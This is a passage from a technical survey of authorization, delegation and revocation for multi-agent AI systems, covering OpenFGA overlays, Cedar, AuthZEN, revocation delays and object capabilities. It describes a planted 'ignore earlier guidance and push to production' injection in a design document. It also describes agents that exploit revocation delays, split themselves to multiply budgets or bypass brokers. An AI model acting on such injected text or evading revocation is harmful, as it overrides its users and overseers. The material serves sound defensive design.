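Ibrahim and Li prove that their rules never give an agent access without a person behind it. Their soundness theorem says that if an agent *a* has permission *r* on object *o*, there is a person *u* for whom all of the following hold:

1. *u* has permission *r* on *o* under the original rules.
2. A chain of valid delegations leads from *u* to *a*.
3. *a* has an active session in a scope that covers *o*.

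The proof works backwards from the formula. Any agent that the formula allows must be in the intersection, because agents are a new type of party and cannot be in the original set *D*ᵣ(*o*). Membership of InScope(*o*) establishes condition 3, and membership of Chainᵣ(*o*) establishes conditions 1 and 2. So if an edit leaves no person who meets all three conditions, the next check on the edited record refuses the agent. A separate lemma shows that a company can add the overlay for agents to a system already in use without changing what any existing user can do.

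The theorem depends on six assumptions about how the designer combines the two sets of rules. The new names must not clash with existing ones, and agents must be separate from all existing parties. Every chain must start from a set that contains only people, all of whom have the permission in question. The definitions must not be circular. If agents inherit access from a parent folder, people must inherit it in the same way.

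These assumptions cover only the rules, so the proof can hold even when a recorded fact is false. If an attacker gets the relations writer to record a delegation that Alice never made, the proof still holds and the agent gets access. The guarantee also applies only to actions that go through an enforcement point. Ibrahim and Li assume a central, trusted domain that all the agents can reach, so the design does not specify how two companies that don't trust each other would share a record.

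The theorem also does not specify which actions a delegation covers. Condition 2 requires a chain from Alice to the agent, but does not require each step to include permission *r*. The paper's core schema has only one kind of delegation edge, with no action attached. If Alice's record used such edges, the planner's delegation to the reader would put the reader in the chain for editing as well as reading, and the reader could edit the folder because Alice can. A designer can prevent this by labelling the edges with actions, as in the table above, by attaching conditions to them, or by keeping different resources in separate scopes. Ibrahim and Li leave this choice to the designer and list a formal treatment of narrowing as future work.

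The person in the theorem need not be the one whose task the agent is carrying out. The reader could use its finance department delegation while working for Alice, so the confused deputy problem remains. OpenFGA's task model protects better against this because a permission given to a finance task does not apply to Alice's task.

### A malicious document

The paper gives an example with agents much like Alice's. A planner coordinates work on a software project, a document reader analyses the specifications, and a coding agent can change the repository. One design document contains a planted instruction to ignore earlier guidance and push the repository's contents to production.

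The document may well influence the reader's output. But the planner gave the reader authority only to view documents, so if the reader tries to open the repository, call another tool or act outside its scope, the enforcement point sends the request to the engine, which denies it. The push can go ahead only if the coding agent attempts it and has its own valid chain of delegation back to Alice for changing the repository.

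This is a worked example, and Ibrahim and Li did not test a language model with malicious documents. The result also depends on limiting the delegation to viewing, which the core schema enforces only with one of the additions described above. Even then, the reader could repeat the instruction in its summary, and the planner, which is allowed to delegate repository work, could ask the coding agent to carry it out, and every check would succeed. The shared record limits what each agent can do directly, but the planner cannot use it to determine whether a suggestion came from Alice or from an attacker.

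### Do changing chains suit this kind of record?

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) argues that Zanzibar suits fairly fixed structures, such as company hierarchies and shared folders, but has no built-in way to represent chains that agents create as they work. The paper recommends using a Zanzibar-style system for each party's basic permissions and a separate model for how those permissions combine along a chain.

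*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) makes a similar criticism and adds two others. Permissions may change during a long task. An agent may also combine several sources, each of which it is allowed to read, into a result it should not have.

Ibrahim and Li's overlay resolves part of this criticism. It records delegations as they happen and follows the chains with ordinary Zanzibar-style rules, which suggests that a separate engine isn't always necessary. It can also respond to changes partway through a task because it checks each action against the current record. It is less convincing on how authority narrows at each step, which the designer has to specify. It also doesn't cover combined results. If the reader summarises a salary list and a staff directory in one document, the summary is a new object, and its permissions depend on where the application saves it.

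### How much the extra checks cost

Ibrahim and Li measured how much their additions slow down OpenFGA. They generated data for a model based on Google Drive, with nested folders and documents, and another based on Slack, with workspaces and channels. The 13 cases ranged from about a hundred triples to about 786,000. In each case, they ran 1,000 checks on the original model and 1,000 operations on the version with agents. Of those operations, 80% were checks and 20% were writes, each of which recorded a new delegation, a new session and its scope.

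The smallest and largest cases gave these results:

| Case | Triples with agents | Median check, original | Median check, with agents | Mean check, relative to original | Median write |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive, smallest | 150 | 2.0 ms | 2.2 ms | 1.1 times | 5.2 ms |
| Drive, largest | 786,300 | 5.3 ms | 6.8 ms | 2.2 times | 9.4 ms |
| Slack, smallest | 120 | 2.0 ms | 2.0 ms | 1.0 times | 4.5 ms |
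| Slack, largest | 386,700 | 3.7 ms | 4.5 ms | 2.2 times | 5.2 ms |

The median check time stayed below 7 milliseconds throughout, and the median write time was between 4.5 and 9.4 milliseconds. Memory use rose by at most 20%. An agent that made 50 tool calls, each with a 7-millisecond check, would spend about a third of a second on checks, which is short compared with the time a language model usually takes to plan and carry out 50 steps.

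The mean rose much more than the median in the larger cases, so a minority of checks must have been considerably slower. Ibrahim and Li do not report how slow the worst 1% or 5% were, which an operator would want to know. Only the version with agents had to handle writes at the same time as checks, so some of the slowdown may come from the writes rather than the more complicated rules.

The tests used only synthetic data and delegation chains of at most three steps. They ran on a single machine with a laptop processor (an Intel Core i7-1360P) and 16 gigabytes of memory. A company's own servers might be faster, but checks would also have to travel over a network. *Subjects, Not Authors* measured checks in a different system, a test version of software for exchanging data between companies. There, checking the agreement before every action added about 20 milliseconds to each tool call, or one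 second over a 50-step plan.

The writes in Ibrahim and Li's benchmark only added triples. The results therefore show that recording a new delegation is quick, but they do not measure how soon an agent loses access after someone deletes a delegation.

### Policy engines

A shared record can also hold written rules. Cedar, which Amazon developed and released as open source, is a language for such rules and an engine that evaluates them. Each rule permits or forbids certain parties to perform certain actions on certain resources. Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, and a matching "forbid" overrides every "permit". Alice's change could take the form of a single new rule:

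`forbid (principal == Agent::"planner", action == Action::"edit", resource in Folder::"project");`

Once an evaluation uses the new rule, the planner cannot edit, even if other rules allow it. Nobody has to find and remove each rule that gave it permission. Zagidulin and Caballero consider this precise, immediate withdrawal of permission one of Cedar's strengths. However, engines that keep a local copy of the rules must receive the update first.

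Cedar's other advantage is that it has no loops or recursion, so an analysis tool can determine whether one set of rules permits anything that another does not. Before the planner delegates to the reader, for example, the system could prove that the reader's rules allow no more than the planner's. The engine doesn't run this analysis when it answers a request, so somebody has to build it into the process.

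Delegation chains are harder to handle because Cedar has no built-in concept of one party acting through another. If the planner's and the reader's permissions are separate rules, removing the planner's leaves the reader's in place. A developer can store each delegation as a data item linked to its parent and write rules that require every link to be valid. This would reproduce much of what Ibrahim and Li's overlay provides. Rules based on attributes can also grant or remove access unintentionally. For example, if a rule lets everyone in the design department edit a folder, a routine change to someone's department can change whether they have access.

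Zagidulin and Caballero describe Clawdrey Hepburn, an autonomous agent already working under Cedar. Its operator wrote rules for which social media accounts it may follow and how it may use its credentials and payment card. A Cedar engine checks every action against these rules before the agent takes it. The agent still holds its credentials, but the rules limit what it can do with them.

The choice between the two approaches depends largely on what changes most often. A relationship system suits cases where people and agents keep sharing particular folders, because each change is recorded as a new fact. If access depends on general conditions, such as the time of day or the size of a payment, a policy engine is more convenient. OpenFGA also supports conditions and Cedar supports groups, so each can handle some of the cases that suit the other.

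### A common way to ask

The folder service needs a way to query whichever engine the company uses. AuthZEN, a standard from the OpenID Foundation, defines the messages between an enforcement point and a decision point, the component that works out the answer. The enforcement point sends a subject, an action, a resource and any relevant context, and the decision point returns yes or no. The company can then change engines without redesigning every service. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved* (2026), members approved the standard in January 2026 by 81 votes to 1, with 25 abstentions.

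AuthZEN leaves the policy language and the stored record to each engine, so it cannot guarantee that one edit will change every later decision. That depends on whether the engine reads a shared record and whether the enforcement point requests a decision before each action.

It also has no standard way to describe a chain of delegation. Each request names one subject, so when the reader acts for the planner, which acts for Alice, the service has to put the other two names in the context, with no guarantee that the decision point will interpret them as intended. Zagidulin and Caballero point to an open proposal to add a delegation chain to the standard. They also note that the decision point must already have information about the subject, which is awkward for short-lived agents.

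In June, the OpenID Foundation (2026) adopted working drafts of two extensions that address other gaps. One covers tool calls made through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. This extension names the human user as the subject and the agent in the context, and can include details of the call, such as which file the agent wants to change. The other covers requests that need approval first. After someone approves a request, the decision point evaluates it again under the current rules, so approval alone does not grant access.

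A related draft lets the agent receive an OAuth token after approval. The token cannot outlast the approval, but a service that verifies it locally does not check with the decision point again. The token then acts as a copy of the permission, which the shared record was meant to avoid.

### Who can start a chain

Suppose Bob owns a folder and has let Alice read it. Under Ibrahim and Li's rules, she can pass that access to her agents without asking him. *Subjects, Not Authors* objects to this, and the objection is most serious when Alice and Bob work for different companies and a contract governs what her company may do with the data.

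Bob does have some control. He can remove Alice's access, which also cuts off her agents, but then she can't do her own work. If he controls which scope the folder belongs to, he can keep it out of any scope where agents have sessions, which would exclude all agents, including useful ones. A designer could also add a condition to the intersection that admits only agents Bob has approved, but Bob could hardly approve each one if Alice's planner creates new agents every few minutes.

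*Subjects, Not Authors* instead proposes that the owner set a ceiling in advance, stating which data any sub-agent may read, what it may do with them, for what purpose, and how many steps of delegation are allowed. Whoever holds the permission can delegate freely within that ceiling. The paper's example is a certificate of origin, a trade document that contains public facts about goods along with the identities of the exporter and the buyer. The owner allows sub-agents to read only the public facts. A sub-agent can then check the product's customs code, but one doing a risk assessment cannot look up the buyer's name. The paper presents this as a design and does not test how often the ceiling would block legitimate work.

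There are limits to what an owner can enforce this way. Zagidulin and Caballero consider a ban on further delegation a mistake, because a party with access can always fetch the data and pass them on, and a ban only makes this harder to see. The ceiling can be bypassed in the same way, since if Alice's main agent is allowed to read a field that her sub-agents cannot, it can copy the value into a sub-agent's prompt without another check. The ceiling still stops sub-agents from fetching restricted data directly, and Bob could look for their refused requests in the log.

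## How fast and how far does one edit take effect?

With a shared record, Alice can take away the planner's permission to edit her folder by deleting one entry, but the change may not take effect everywhere at once. Services may still be reading older copies of the record, and some of the planner's requests may already have passed the permission check. The planner may also have given work to other agents, and Alice may or may not want that work to stop.

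### Adding up the withdrawal delay

Large systems keep copies of the record, called replicas, in several places so that each service can read one nearby. A service may also cache recent answers, or run its own policy engine with a full copy of the rules. All these copies take time to reflect a change. Even when a check uses the newest record, some time passes before the action it allows takes effect.

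Suppose the replicas receive every change within 2 seconds, the folder service caches answers for 10 seconds, and a file change can take 3 seconds to reach storage after its check. The slowest case looks like this:

| Time after Alice's change | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The main record changes from "edit" to "read" |
| Just under 2 seconds | The folder service asks a replica that still has "edit", and caches the answer |
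| Just under 12 seconds | The planner asks to change a file, and the service relies on the cached answer |
| Just under 15 seconds | The file change reaches storage |

The withdrawal delay is therefore up to 2 + 10 + 3 = 15 seconds. It will often be shorter, because it reaches 15 seconds only if the folder service queries the replica at the worst moment. With a self-contained token, the token's remaining lifetime replaces the cache time in this sum.

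Without the cache, the longest delay falls to 5 seconds, but the record has to be looked up more often. If 1,000 agents each make five checks a second, that means 5,000 lookups a second, compared with 100 with the cache if each agent kept repeating the same check. A system on Zanzibar's scale could easily handle 5,000. A smaller company could cache permission to read and look up permission to edit or delete every time.

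The number of actions an agent can take during the delay may matter more than the delay's length. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) suggests multiplying the agent's rate of work by the sum of the cache time and the time a change takes to spread. If the cache time is 10 seconds and a change takes 2 seconds to spread, an agent taking five actions a second could get 5 × (10 + 2) = 60 actions accepted after Alice's change. A thousand such agents under the same rule could get 60,000 accepted.

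The 15-second maximum holds only if every part of the delay has a limit. If a message sending a change from the record to a policy engine gets lost, the engine may keep using the old rules until somebody notices. To prevent this, the engine can discard its copy of the rules after a set time without contact.

### How long cloud providers take

Documented delays at large cloud providers can be much longer than 15 seconds. According to Google Cloud's help page *Access change propagation*, last updated in August 2026, a change to a permission policy typically takes effect in 2 minutes but can take 7 minutes or longer. Removing someone from a group that has access typically takes several minutes to take effect and can take hours. Removing a member generally takes longer to spread than adding one.

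Pang and colleagues reported that Google built its cloud permission system on top of Zanzibar, so a fast record does not guarantee that changes take effect quickly in the products that use it.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a delay of several seconds or longer before a policy change takes effect. An administrator who changes a policy and reads it back sees the new version immediately, but permission checks may still use the old one, so reading the settings is a poor way to confirm that an agent has lost access. Attempting the forbidden action with the agent's identity is a better test, although it checks only the server that answers the request.

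Deleting a credential can also take time to have an effect. The security company Aikido found that Google API keys kept working for up to 23 minutes after deletion, according to Hackread's *Deleted Google API Keys Remain Active up to 23 Minutes, Study Finds*. Keys for service accounts, which programs use to identify themselves, stopped working after about 5 seconds. Google closed Aikido's report without a fix, calling the delay a known property of the system.

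An attacker can exploit even a short delay. Aikido cites an earlier finding that deleted AWS keys worked for another 4 seconds, during which a holder could use them to create new credentials. An agent that is allowed to delegate could similarly try to appoint another agent before its own access ends. If the record traces every chain of delegation back to a person, the new delegation fails along with the old one, but a newly issued token could outlast both.

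### Zanzibar's "new enemy" problem

Suppose Alice removes Bob from a document's access list, then asks Charlie to add confidential figures. If Bob's next request reaches a replica that has not received the removal, he may see the new figures. Pang and colleagues call this the "new enemy" problem. Bob could already read the old text, so a few more seconds of access to it would probably do little harm. The system mainly has to avoid applying an old access list to new contents.

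The problem can also arise between two changes to permissions. Suppose Alice removes Bob from a folder's access list, and Charlie then moves documents into the folder, where they inherit that list. If a check applies Charlie's change but not Alice's, Bob can open the documents.

Zanzibar prevents both with timestamps. It stores permissions in Spanner, a Google database that gives every change a timestamp and guarantees that a change always has a later timestamp than the changes that led to it. Each check reads the record as it stood at a single moment. To make sure that this moment is recent enough, applications store a small token called a zookie with their data:

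1. Alice removes Bob, and Spanner gives the change the timestamp *T*₀.
2. When Charlie is about to save the figures, the application asks Zanzibar whether Charlie may change the document. Zanzibar answers this kind of check from the latest record and returns a zookie that contains a later timestamp, *T*₁. The application saves it with the new text.
3. When Bob tries to open the document, the application sends the zookie with its check. Zanzibar can use the record as it stood at any time *T*₂ that is no earlier than *T*₁.

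Since *T*₂ ≥ *T*₁ > *T*₀, the check takes Bob's removal into account. A zookie only limits how old the record may be, and doesn't give anyone access.

This arrangement lets Zanzibar answer most checks from a nearby replica. Replicas may be up to about 8 seconds behind, so a check whose zookie is more than 10 seconds old can usually use local data. A check with a newer zookie often has to wait for a reply from another region. In the week that Pang and colleagues sampled, checks with older zookies were about a hundred times as common as checks with newer ones. Zanzibar also rounds the evaluation times of checks up to the next second or ten seconds, so that many checks can share a cached answer.

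If the folder service uses Zanzibar this way, Alice's change from "edit" to "read" takes effect the next time the planner tries to change a file. That attempt triggers a check against the latest record and fails. Only a file change that has already passed its check can still go through.

Removing an agent's permission to read takes effect less quickly. If nobody has changed a document since Alice removed the reader, the zookie stored with the document is older than the removal, and the reader may still be able to open it for a short time. The application can prevent this by sending the zookie that Zanzibar returned when Alice removed the reader. AuthZed, the company behind an open-source system modelled on Zanzibar, advises applications to replace the stored token whenever a resource's contents or access list changes. But one delegation from Alice to the planner may cover thousands of documents,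 and the application would then have to replace the token on each one or store a separate token for the delegation.

### When the record is unreachable

If the folder service cannot reach the record, it must either refuse the planner's requests or allow them without confirming that the planner still has permission. Refusing is safer, but it means no agent can work unless the record is available. Pang and colleagues made high availability a goal for Zanzibar because services would otherwise have to deny users access. A record available 99.9% of the time would be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. During that time every agent would stop, perhaps halfway through a task.

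In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, Zhu and Wang (2026) present a design that refuses permission when an answer is missing or uncertain, even after a timer has run out.

A service can also keep using the last answer for a limited time. If that limit is 10 minutes, short outages go unnoticed, but the longest withdrawal delay rises from 15 seconds to a little over 10 minutes. An attacker who has taken over the planner and can block the folder service's connection to the record could use this delay to keep editing for 10 minutes after Alice withdrew permission. The service can reduce this risk by accepting old answers for reading and refusing anything hard to undo, such as deletions and payments.

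### Two routes to the same agent

After an edit reaches every copy, the system must still determine which other agents lose access. A common rule is to stop the agent that lost its delegation and every agent below it in the chain of delegation. This is correct if each agent has only one delegator, but if agents are shared, the rule can stop some that still have authority from another delegator.

Suppose Alice and Bob can both read the project folder. Alice delegates this permission to her planner, and Bob delegates it to a scheduling agent. Both agents delegate it to the reader agent, which passes it to a translator. The two routes to the reader agent form a diamond if Alice and Bob get their access from the same source.

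Liu and colleagues define the agents that should lose access when someone withdraws a delegation *e* from a graph *G*:

Lost(*e*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*})

Here reach(*G*) is the set of agents that at least one chain of valid delegations connects to a trusted starting point, such as Alice or Bob. The backslash means "except for". The formula therefore selects the agents that had a valid chain before the withdrawal and have none afterwards. In the example, the two rules give these results:

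| Delegation withdrawn | Agents stopped by the simple rule | Agents stopped by VERA's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Planner to reader | Reader, translator | None |
| Scheduler to reader | Reader, translator | None |
| Both of the above | Reader, translator | Reader, translator |
| Reader to translator | Translator | Translator |

Withdrawing either delegation alone stops no agent, but withdrawing both leaves the reader and translator without a valid chain. If the system works out the effect of each withdrawal separately from the original graph and then combines the results, it will wrongly let both agents continue. It must remove both delegations before it looks for surviving chains. In tests on 200 random graphs, Liu and colleagues found that in about 21% of the cases they sampled, combining separate results missed at least one agent that should have been stopped.

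The researchers also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agent systems, and repeated each 20 times. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had more than one delegator. They then replayed 320 withdrawals in which the affected agent had another valid delegation. In all 320, VERA's rule kept the agent running and the simple rule stopped it. These results follow from the definitions of the two rules, so they don't show which rule an owner would prefer. The frequency of shared agents is more informative, though the researchers designed the workflows themselves.

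Sharing between companies causes the opposite error. If Alice's company stops only the agents in its own register, an agent at another company may keep access that came entirely through her planner. A rule limited to one company's register failed in this way in all 880 withdrawals that should have stopped an agent at another company.

A system that holds every delegation can avoid both errors by looking for a valid chain at each check, as Ibrahim and Li's overlay does. In the replay, checking against the complete graph gave the correct answer for all 1,960 withdrawals tested. VERA is for companies that share no such record. It gives them signed evidence of delegations and withdrawals, which they can check without contacting a central service. Working out who loses access took about 2 milliseconds in a graph of 2,000 agents, but a company that has not yet received a withdrawal will keep accepting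 the withdrawn delegation. Liu and colleagues rely on a separate system to deliver withdrawals.

Keeping a shared agent running is not always right. If Alice discovers that an attacker controls the reader, she should stop it completely, even if others have delegated to it. If company policy requires approval from both Alice and Bob, losing either approval should end access. The reader might also use Bob's permission to finish jobs from Alice's planner. To prevent that, each check has to establish which task a request belongs to. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that joint approval and permissions tied to a particular route need different rules.

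### Cutting off an agent's descendants

Zhu and Wang propose a stricter rule for agents that modify their own software. Such an agent may replace itself with a new version, split into several, or go back to an old version. If each version receives a copy of its predecessor's permissions, an agent with 100 units to spend can split into two agents that spend 200 between them. A copy that is offline when the owner revokes the original may also present its old permission later.

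Their design keeps an outside ledger of these versions, which they call generations. Each generation *g* has one parent and a list of identifiers, *A*(*g*), which contains its own identifier and everything on its parent's list:

*A*(*g*) = *A*(parent of *g*) ∪ {identifier of *g*}

To revoke a generation and all its descendants, the owner adds its identifier to a set of cuts. A component called a broker stands between the agents and every protected action. It refuses any generation whose list contains a cut identifier:

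*g* may act only if *A*(*g*) ∩ Cuts = ∅

Suppose version 1 of the planner creates version 2, which splits into versions 3 and 4. If Alice cuts version 2, the broker also refuses versions 3 and 4 because both have version 2 on their lists. Nobody has to find them or send them a message. If version 4 has been offline for a week, the broker refuses its first request when it returns.

Zhu and Wang prove that once the ledger contains a cut, the broker cannot accept new actions from any generation descended from the cut one. The proof requires that descendants inherit the whole list and that cuts are never removed. The broker must also check the cuts and record the action in a single step, so that each action falls clearly before or after the cut. This removes the delay from caches and replicas, but every protected action has to go through the ledger, and agents cannot work when it is unreachable.

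Under Zhu and Wang's rule, a cut is also permanent. Agents below it stay blocked, whereas in the record of Alice's delegations, restoring the planner's read permission could also restore the reader's old access. To use a blocked agent again, the owner has to set up a new generation with a grant that doesn't depend on the old one. The single-parent rule also rules out the diamond, so Zhu and Wang don't need to decide whether an agent with a surviving route should continue.

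The researchers tested a prototype on 32 cases whose correct answers they had set in advance, and it gave the expected answer in all of them. A simplified rule that revokes access along delegation links got 23 right. Twenty-four of the cases changed one of six parts of an agent, such as its code or its choice of model. Some of these changes were harmless, while others added permissions or weakened the controls. The other eight cases involved events such as replacement, splitting, revocation and rollback.

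That comparison provides little evidence about revocation. Only one case directly tested whether a descendant could keep using permissions from a revoked ancestor, and both methods handled it correctly. The simpler rule's nine errors involved weakened controls, split permissions, overlapping versions and rollback. The full design's advantage was in tracking versions and budgets.

The proof assumes that every protected action passes through the broker. If the planner also has an API key that the folder service accepts directly, it can bypass the broker and the cut has no effect. A real deployment would also have to authenticate the agents that call the broker, which the prototype does not do.

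### Work already under way

Zhu and Wang's proof covers only new actions. If the broker accepted an action before authority was cut off, the action's later consequences still count as authorised. The same issue affects any system that checks permission when a job joins a queue and runs the job later.

*Nexus* (2026), which describes a system for running agents across cloud servers and personal devices, reports a small test of this in which an agent lost its permissions after queuing a request to read a file. In all six runs, the queued read finished and the system refused the write that was due to follow. Letting the read finish may be acceptable, but Alice would probably want the system to check permissions again before a queued job deleted her folder.

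*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) concludes that the service must check permission again at the moment it commits the action, because permission may end after the agent last checked its status. In the paper's tests, notices and status tools helped agents obey the rules, but they can't replace that final check.

When a service reports that it has revoked a permission, it may only have stopped accepting new requests while earlier ones continue. *When Does Authorization End?* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) defines a stronger condition called effect closure, under which no earlier request can still cause an effect that the owner would reject. Effect closure allows other work to continue.

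Santos-Grueiro tested several widely used systems, including Kubernetes, which manages software on groups of servers, and NATS and Kafka, which carry messages between programs. The tests paused work that had already passed its permission check, changed the permission or cleared the data, waited for the system to report success, and then released the work.

| System | Work held up | Unwanted effects before repair | Repair | Unwanted effects after repair |
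|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes | A request to create a configuration object | 30 of 30 | Check permission again before saving | 0 of 30 |
| NATS | A message already delivered to an application | 30 of 30 | Wait for the application to finish before reporting success | 0 of 30 |
| Kafka | A write accepted under the old permission | 10 of 10 | Block new writes and wait for earlier ones | 0 of 10 |

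These results show that old work can get through, but not how often it does in practice, because the tests deliberately paused the work at the worst moment. In the Kubernetes test, the system was already refusing new requests when it saved the old one. In the NATS test, the system's counters showed no messages left, but the application still held one and later published its result.

Santos-Grueiro's first repair for Kafka waited until every server had applied the deletion of the permission, but a write that had passed its check earlier still reached the log. The eventual repair gives each accepted write a temporary lease. When someone revokes the permission, the system issues no more leases under it and reports success only after the existing ones have ended. Unrelated writes can continue meanwhile.

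This repair reduced the messages handled per second by 15% to 19% in a test with three message servers. The extra wait before reporting success was usually about 19 milliseconds when the servers' information was current, and about 5 seconds after a server restart. The measurements came from a prototype in a single test setup, and the guarantee covers only one kind of write on a fixed set of servers.

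Tools designed for agents may lack the controls needed for such repairs. Suppose Alice approves the latest version of some code on GitHub and asks an agent to merge the code into the main project. If someone adds to it before the merge, the agent may merge a version she never saw. GitHub's programming interface lets the caller name the approved version and refuses the merge if the code has since changed. The official GitHub tool for agents that Santos-Grueiro tested had no such option, and in a controlled run it merged the newer version. An audit of 20 operations found that the agent tools fully preserved a chosen safety control in 11, weakened it in two, omitted it in two and moved the decision elsewhere in five.

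If a connection fails after the planner sends a request, the planner may not know whether the action took place, and Zhou and Zhang warn that trying again can repeat it. In Santos-Grueiro's NATS tests, delivering the same request twice produced two results in all ten trials. Attaching a unique identifier to the request prevented the duplicate, but only while NATS still stored the identifier. A retry also needs a new permission check, since Alice may have changed the record after the first attempt.

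Data that an agent has already read is the hardest to deal with. Zhou and Zhang note that a cached result can remain available after an agent loses access to the source. Alice's company can delete its own caches or check the folder's current permissions before showing an agent a stored summary. It can also clear the agent's working context, but it cannot recall text that the agent has emailed to someone outside the company.

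## How do live object references carry authority?

With a shared record, an agent names a resource and a separate check determines whether the agent may use it. An object capability combines these steps. The agent holds a live reference to the resource and can act on it only by sending requests through that reference. Alice's planner can edit the project folder because somebody gave it a reference to the folder, and no service has to look up who the planner is.

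Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), illustrate the difference with two Unix commands that each copy a file:

```
cp foo.txt bar.txt
cat < foo.txt > bar.txt
```

The first command gives the program `cp` two file names. `cp` has to open the files itself, so it needs permission to open any file the user might name. In the second command, the user's shell opens both files and gives the program `cat` a handle for each. `cat` needs only these handles to do its job. Unix also lets it open every other file the user can, but an object-capability system would give it only the handles.

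A Unix handle is a number that refers to an entry in a table, which the operating system keeps separately for each running program, so an attacker who copies the number to another machine gains nothing. A copied live reference is useless to an attacker for the same reason.

### From Dennis and Van Horn to seL4

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn proposed the original capability model in 1966. In many later designs, the kernel (the core of the operating system) protects each program's capabilities. A program can use them, copy them and pass them on, but cannot alter them or make up new ones. Redell's *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems* (1974) describes a typical capability system, drawing on seven existing or proposed ones, including HYDRA and the Plessey 250. Each capability in this typical system contains an object's identifier, its type and the operations that the holder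 may perform on it.

Later capability systems include KeyKOS, which Hardy helped design, and EROS. The best-known current example is seL4, a small kernel whose developers proved in 2009 that its code matches its specification.

A programming language can enforce the same rules if its runtime stops code from inventing references or accessing another object's private data. C++ doesn't qualify, because a program can turn any number into a pointer. Ordinary Java doesn't either, because its shared static variables let objects affect each other without holding references to each other.

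### Four ways to get a reference

Miller, in *Robust Composition*, a doctoral thesis from 2006, lists the only ways in which one object can come to hold a reference to another. For Alice's agents, they are:

- **Initial conditions:** The planner already has a reference to the folder when the system starts.
- **Creation:** The planner creates a new document, and at first holds the only reference to it.
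- **Endowment:** Alice's application has a reference to the folder and builds it into the planner when it creates the planner.
- **Introduction:** The planner has references to both the folder and the reader, and sends the reader a message that contains the folder reference.

Miller sums up the rules as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no chain of references connects two groups of objects, nothing inside either group can create one. The planner also cannot share its access with an agent it has no way to contact.

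Under these rules, text cannot transfer authority. A planted instruction can contain the name of the payroll folder but not a reference to it. However, the finance department gave the reader in the earlier example a reference to that folder, and a planted instruction could still lead the reader to use the wrong reference. Alice's application can avoid this by starting a new reader for each job with only the references that the job needs.

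### A forwarder with a switch

To pass on less authority than it holds, an object can wrap a reference in another object that accepts fewer operations. To make access revocable, it can add a switch. The following pseudocode does both:

```
function only(target, allowed):
    return new object:
        on any request:
            if its operation is in allowed:
                pass it to target and return the answer
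            else: fail

function makeSwitchable(target):
    enabled = true
    forwarder = new object:
        on any request:
            if enabled: pass it to target and return the answer
            else: fail
    switch = new object:
        off(): enabled = false
        on():  enabled = true
    return forwarder, switch
```

Alice's application makes one forwarder for reading and another for editing. It gives both to the planner and keeps the switches:

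```
toRead, readSwitch = makeSwitchable(only(folder, [read]))
toEdit, editSwitch = makeSwitchable(only(folder, [edit]))
planner.start(toRead, toEdit)
```

The planner passes `toRead` to the reader. When Alice later calls `editSwitch.off()`, the planner's next edit fails, as does an edit by any agent to which the planner gave `toEdit`. Both agents can still read. If the planner had first wrapped `toRead` in a forwarder of its own, it could also cut off the reader without affecting itself:

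| Switch turned off | Planner can edit | Planner can read | Reader can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alice's switch for editing | No | Yes | Yes |
| Alice's switch for reading | Yes | No | No |
| Planner's switch for the reader | Yes | Yes | No |

The variable `enabled` is a very small authority record that the forwarder checks on every request. Because the forwarder and the variable are in the same runtime, the check never reads an out-of-date replica or cache. Requests that have already passed the check can still finish, so withdrawal is delayed only by the time those requests take.

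Miller calls this pattern Redell's caretaker, although Redell described caretakers as a standard "escape hatch" in the systems of the time. Redell saw two drawbacks. Calling the caretaker could take much longer than the memory access it protected, and the recipient got a different type of capability that had to be used differently. Forwarders in modern languages can accept any request that the original object accepts, which largely removes the second problem.

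Redell preferred chains of small links that the operating system would follow itself. Anyone who passes on access can add a link and later cut it to revoke that access. This also works when an agent has two delegators. If the reader has one reference from the planner and another from Bob's scheduling agent, cutting the first leaves the second working, and nobody has to search a graph for remaining routes.

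Some later papers nevertheless claimed that capability systems cannot revoke access. Miller attributes this claim to counting references and ignoring what the objects do. The planner only ever had a reference to a forwarder, not to the folder itself. It keeps that reference after Alice turns the switch off, but the forwarder no longer does anything.

### Direct references and membranes

If Alice gives the planner `folder` itself, there is no variable between them for her to change. Redell considered several ways of taking back a direct reference:

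- The system could search the planner's memory and delete the reference. It would have to stop the planner first, because a running program can keep moving its copies, and the search would miss any copies that the planner had given away.
- The system could forbid copying. The planner could then not even pass the reference to a program that it calls.
- The owner could copy the folder and destroy the original. Everyone would lose access at once, and the owner would have to give a new reference to each party that should keep it.

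The seL4 kernel records where each capability came from, so it can delete every capability derived from a given one, but only on the machine it controls.

A forwarder can also pass back a direct reference to another object. Suppose the planner asks the folder, through `toRead`, to open the budget document, and the folder returns a reference to the document. The planner can keep using that reference after Alice turns off the forwarder, because its requests go directly to the document.

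A membrane prevents this by wrapping every reference that crosses it in either direction and connecting all the wrappers to one switch. The planner receives a wrapped reference to the budget, and anything it obtains through the budget is wrapped too. References going in must also be wrapped because the planner might give the folder an object to notify about changes. Without a wrapper on that object, the folder could use it to send the planner a direct reference to the folder.

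Membranes let plain data through unwrapped. When Alice turns the switch off, the planner loses its references to the folder and the budget but keeps any text it has already read.

In *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns* (2017), Swasey, Garg and Dreyer gave the first general, machine-checked specifications of caretakers and membranes and used them to verify example programs. A working system still needs a runtime that enforces the rules and code that implements the patterns correctly.

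### Cloudflare's Code Mode

Cloudflare uses live references to run code that language models write. Most agents call tools one at a time, and each result goes back through the model. In *Code Mode* (2025), Varda and Pai instead have the model write a program that calls several tools and returns only the final result. The program runs on Workers, Cloudflare's platform for running customers' JavaScript. Their main aim was efficiency, and Cloudflare's *Dynamic Workers, now in open beta* (2026) reports that the approach uses up to 80% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes).

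The program runs in a sandbox, which isolates it from other software. On many platforms, a program reaches a private service by sending it a network request with an API key. The Code Mode sandbox blocks direct network requests and instead gives the program bindings, live objects that represent particular services. *Sandboxing in Cloudflare Workers* (Varda, 2025), a discussion group post, describes this as a capability-based permissions model in which the program that starts the sandbox normally acts as its supervisor.

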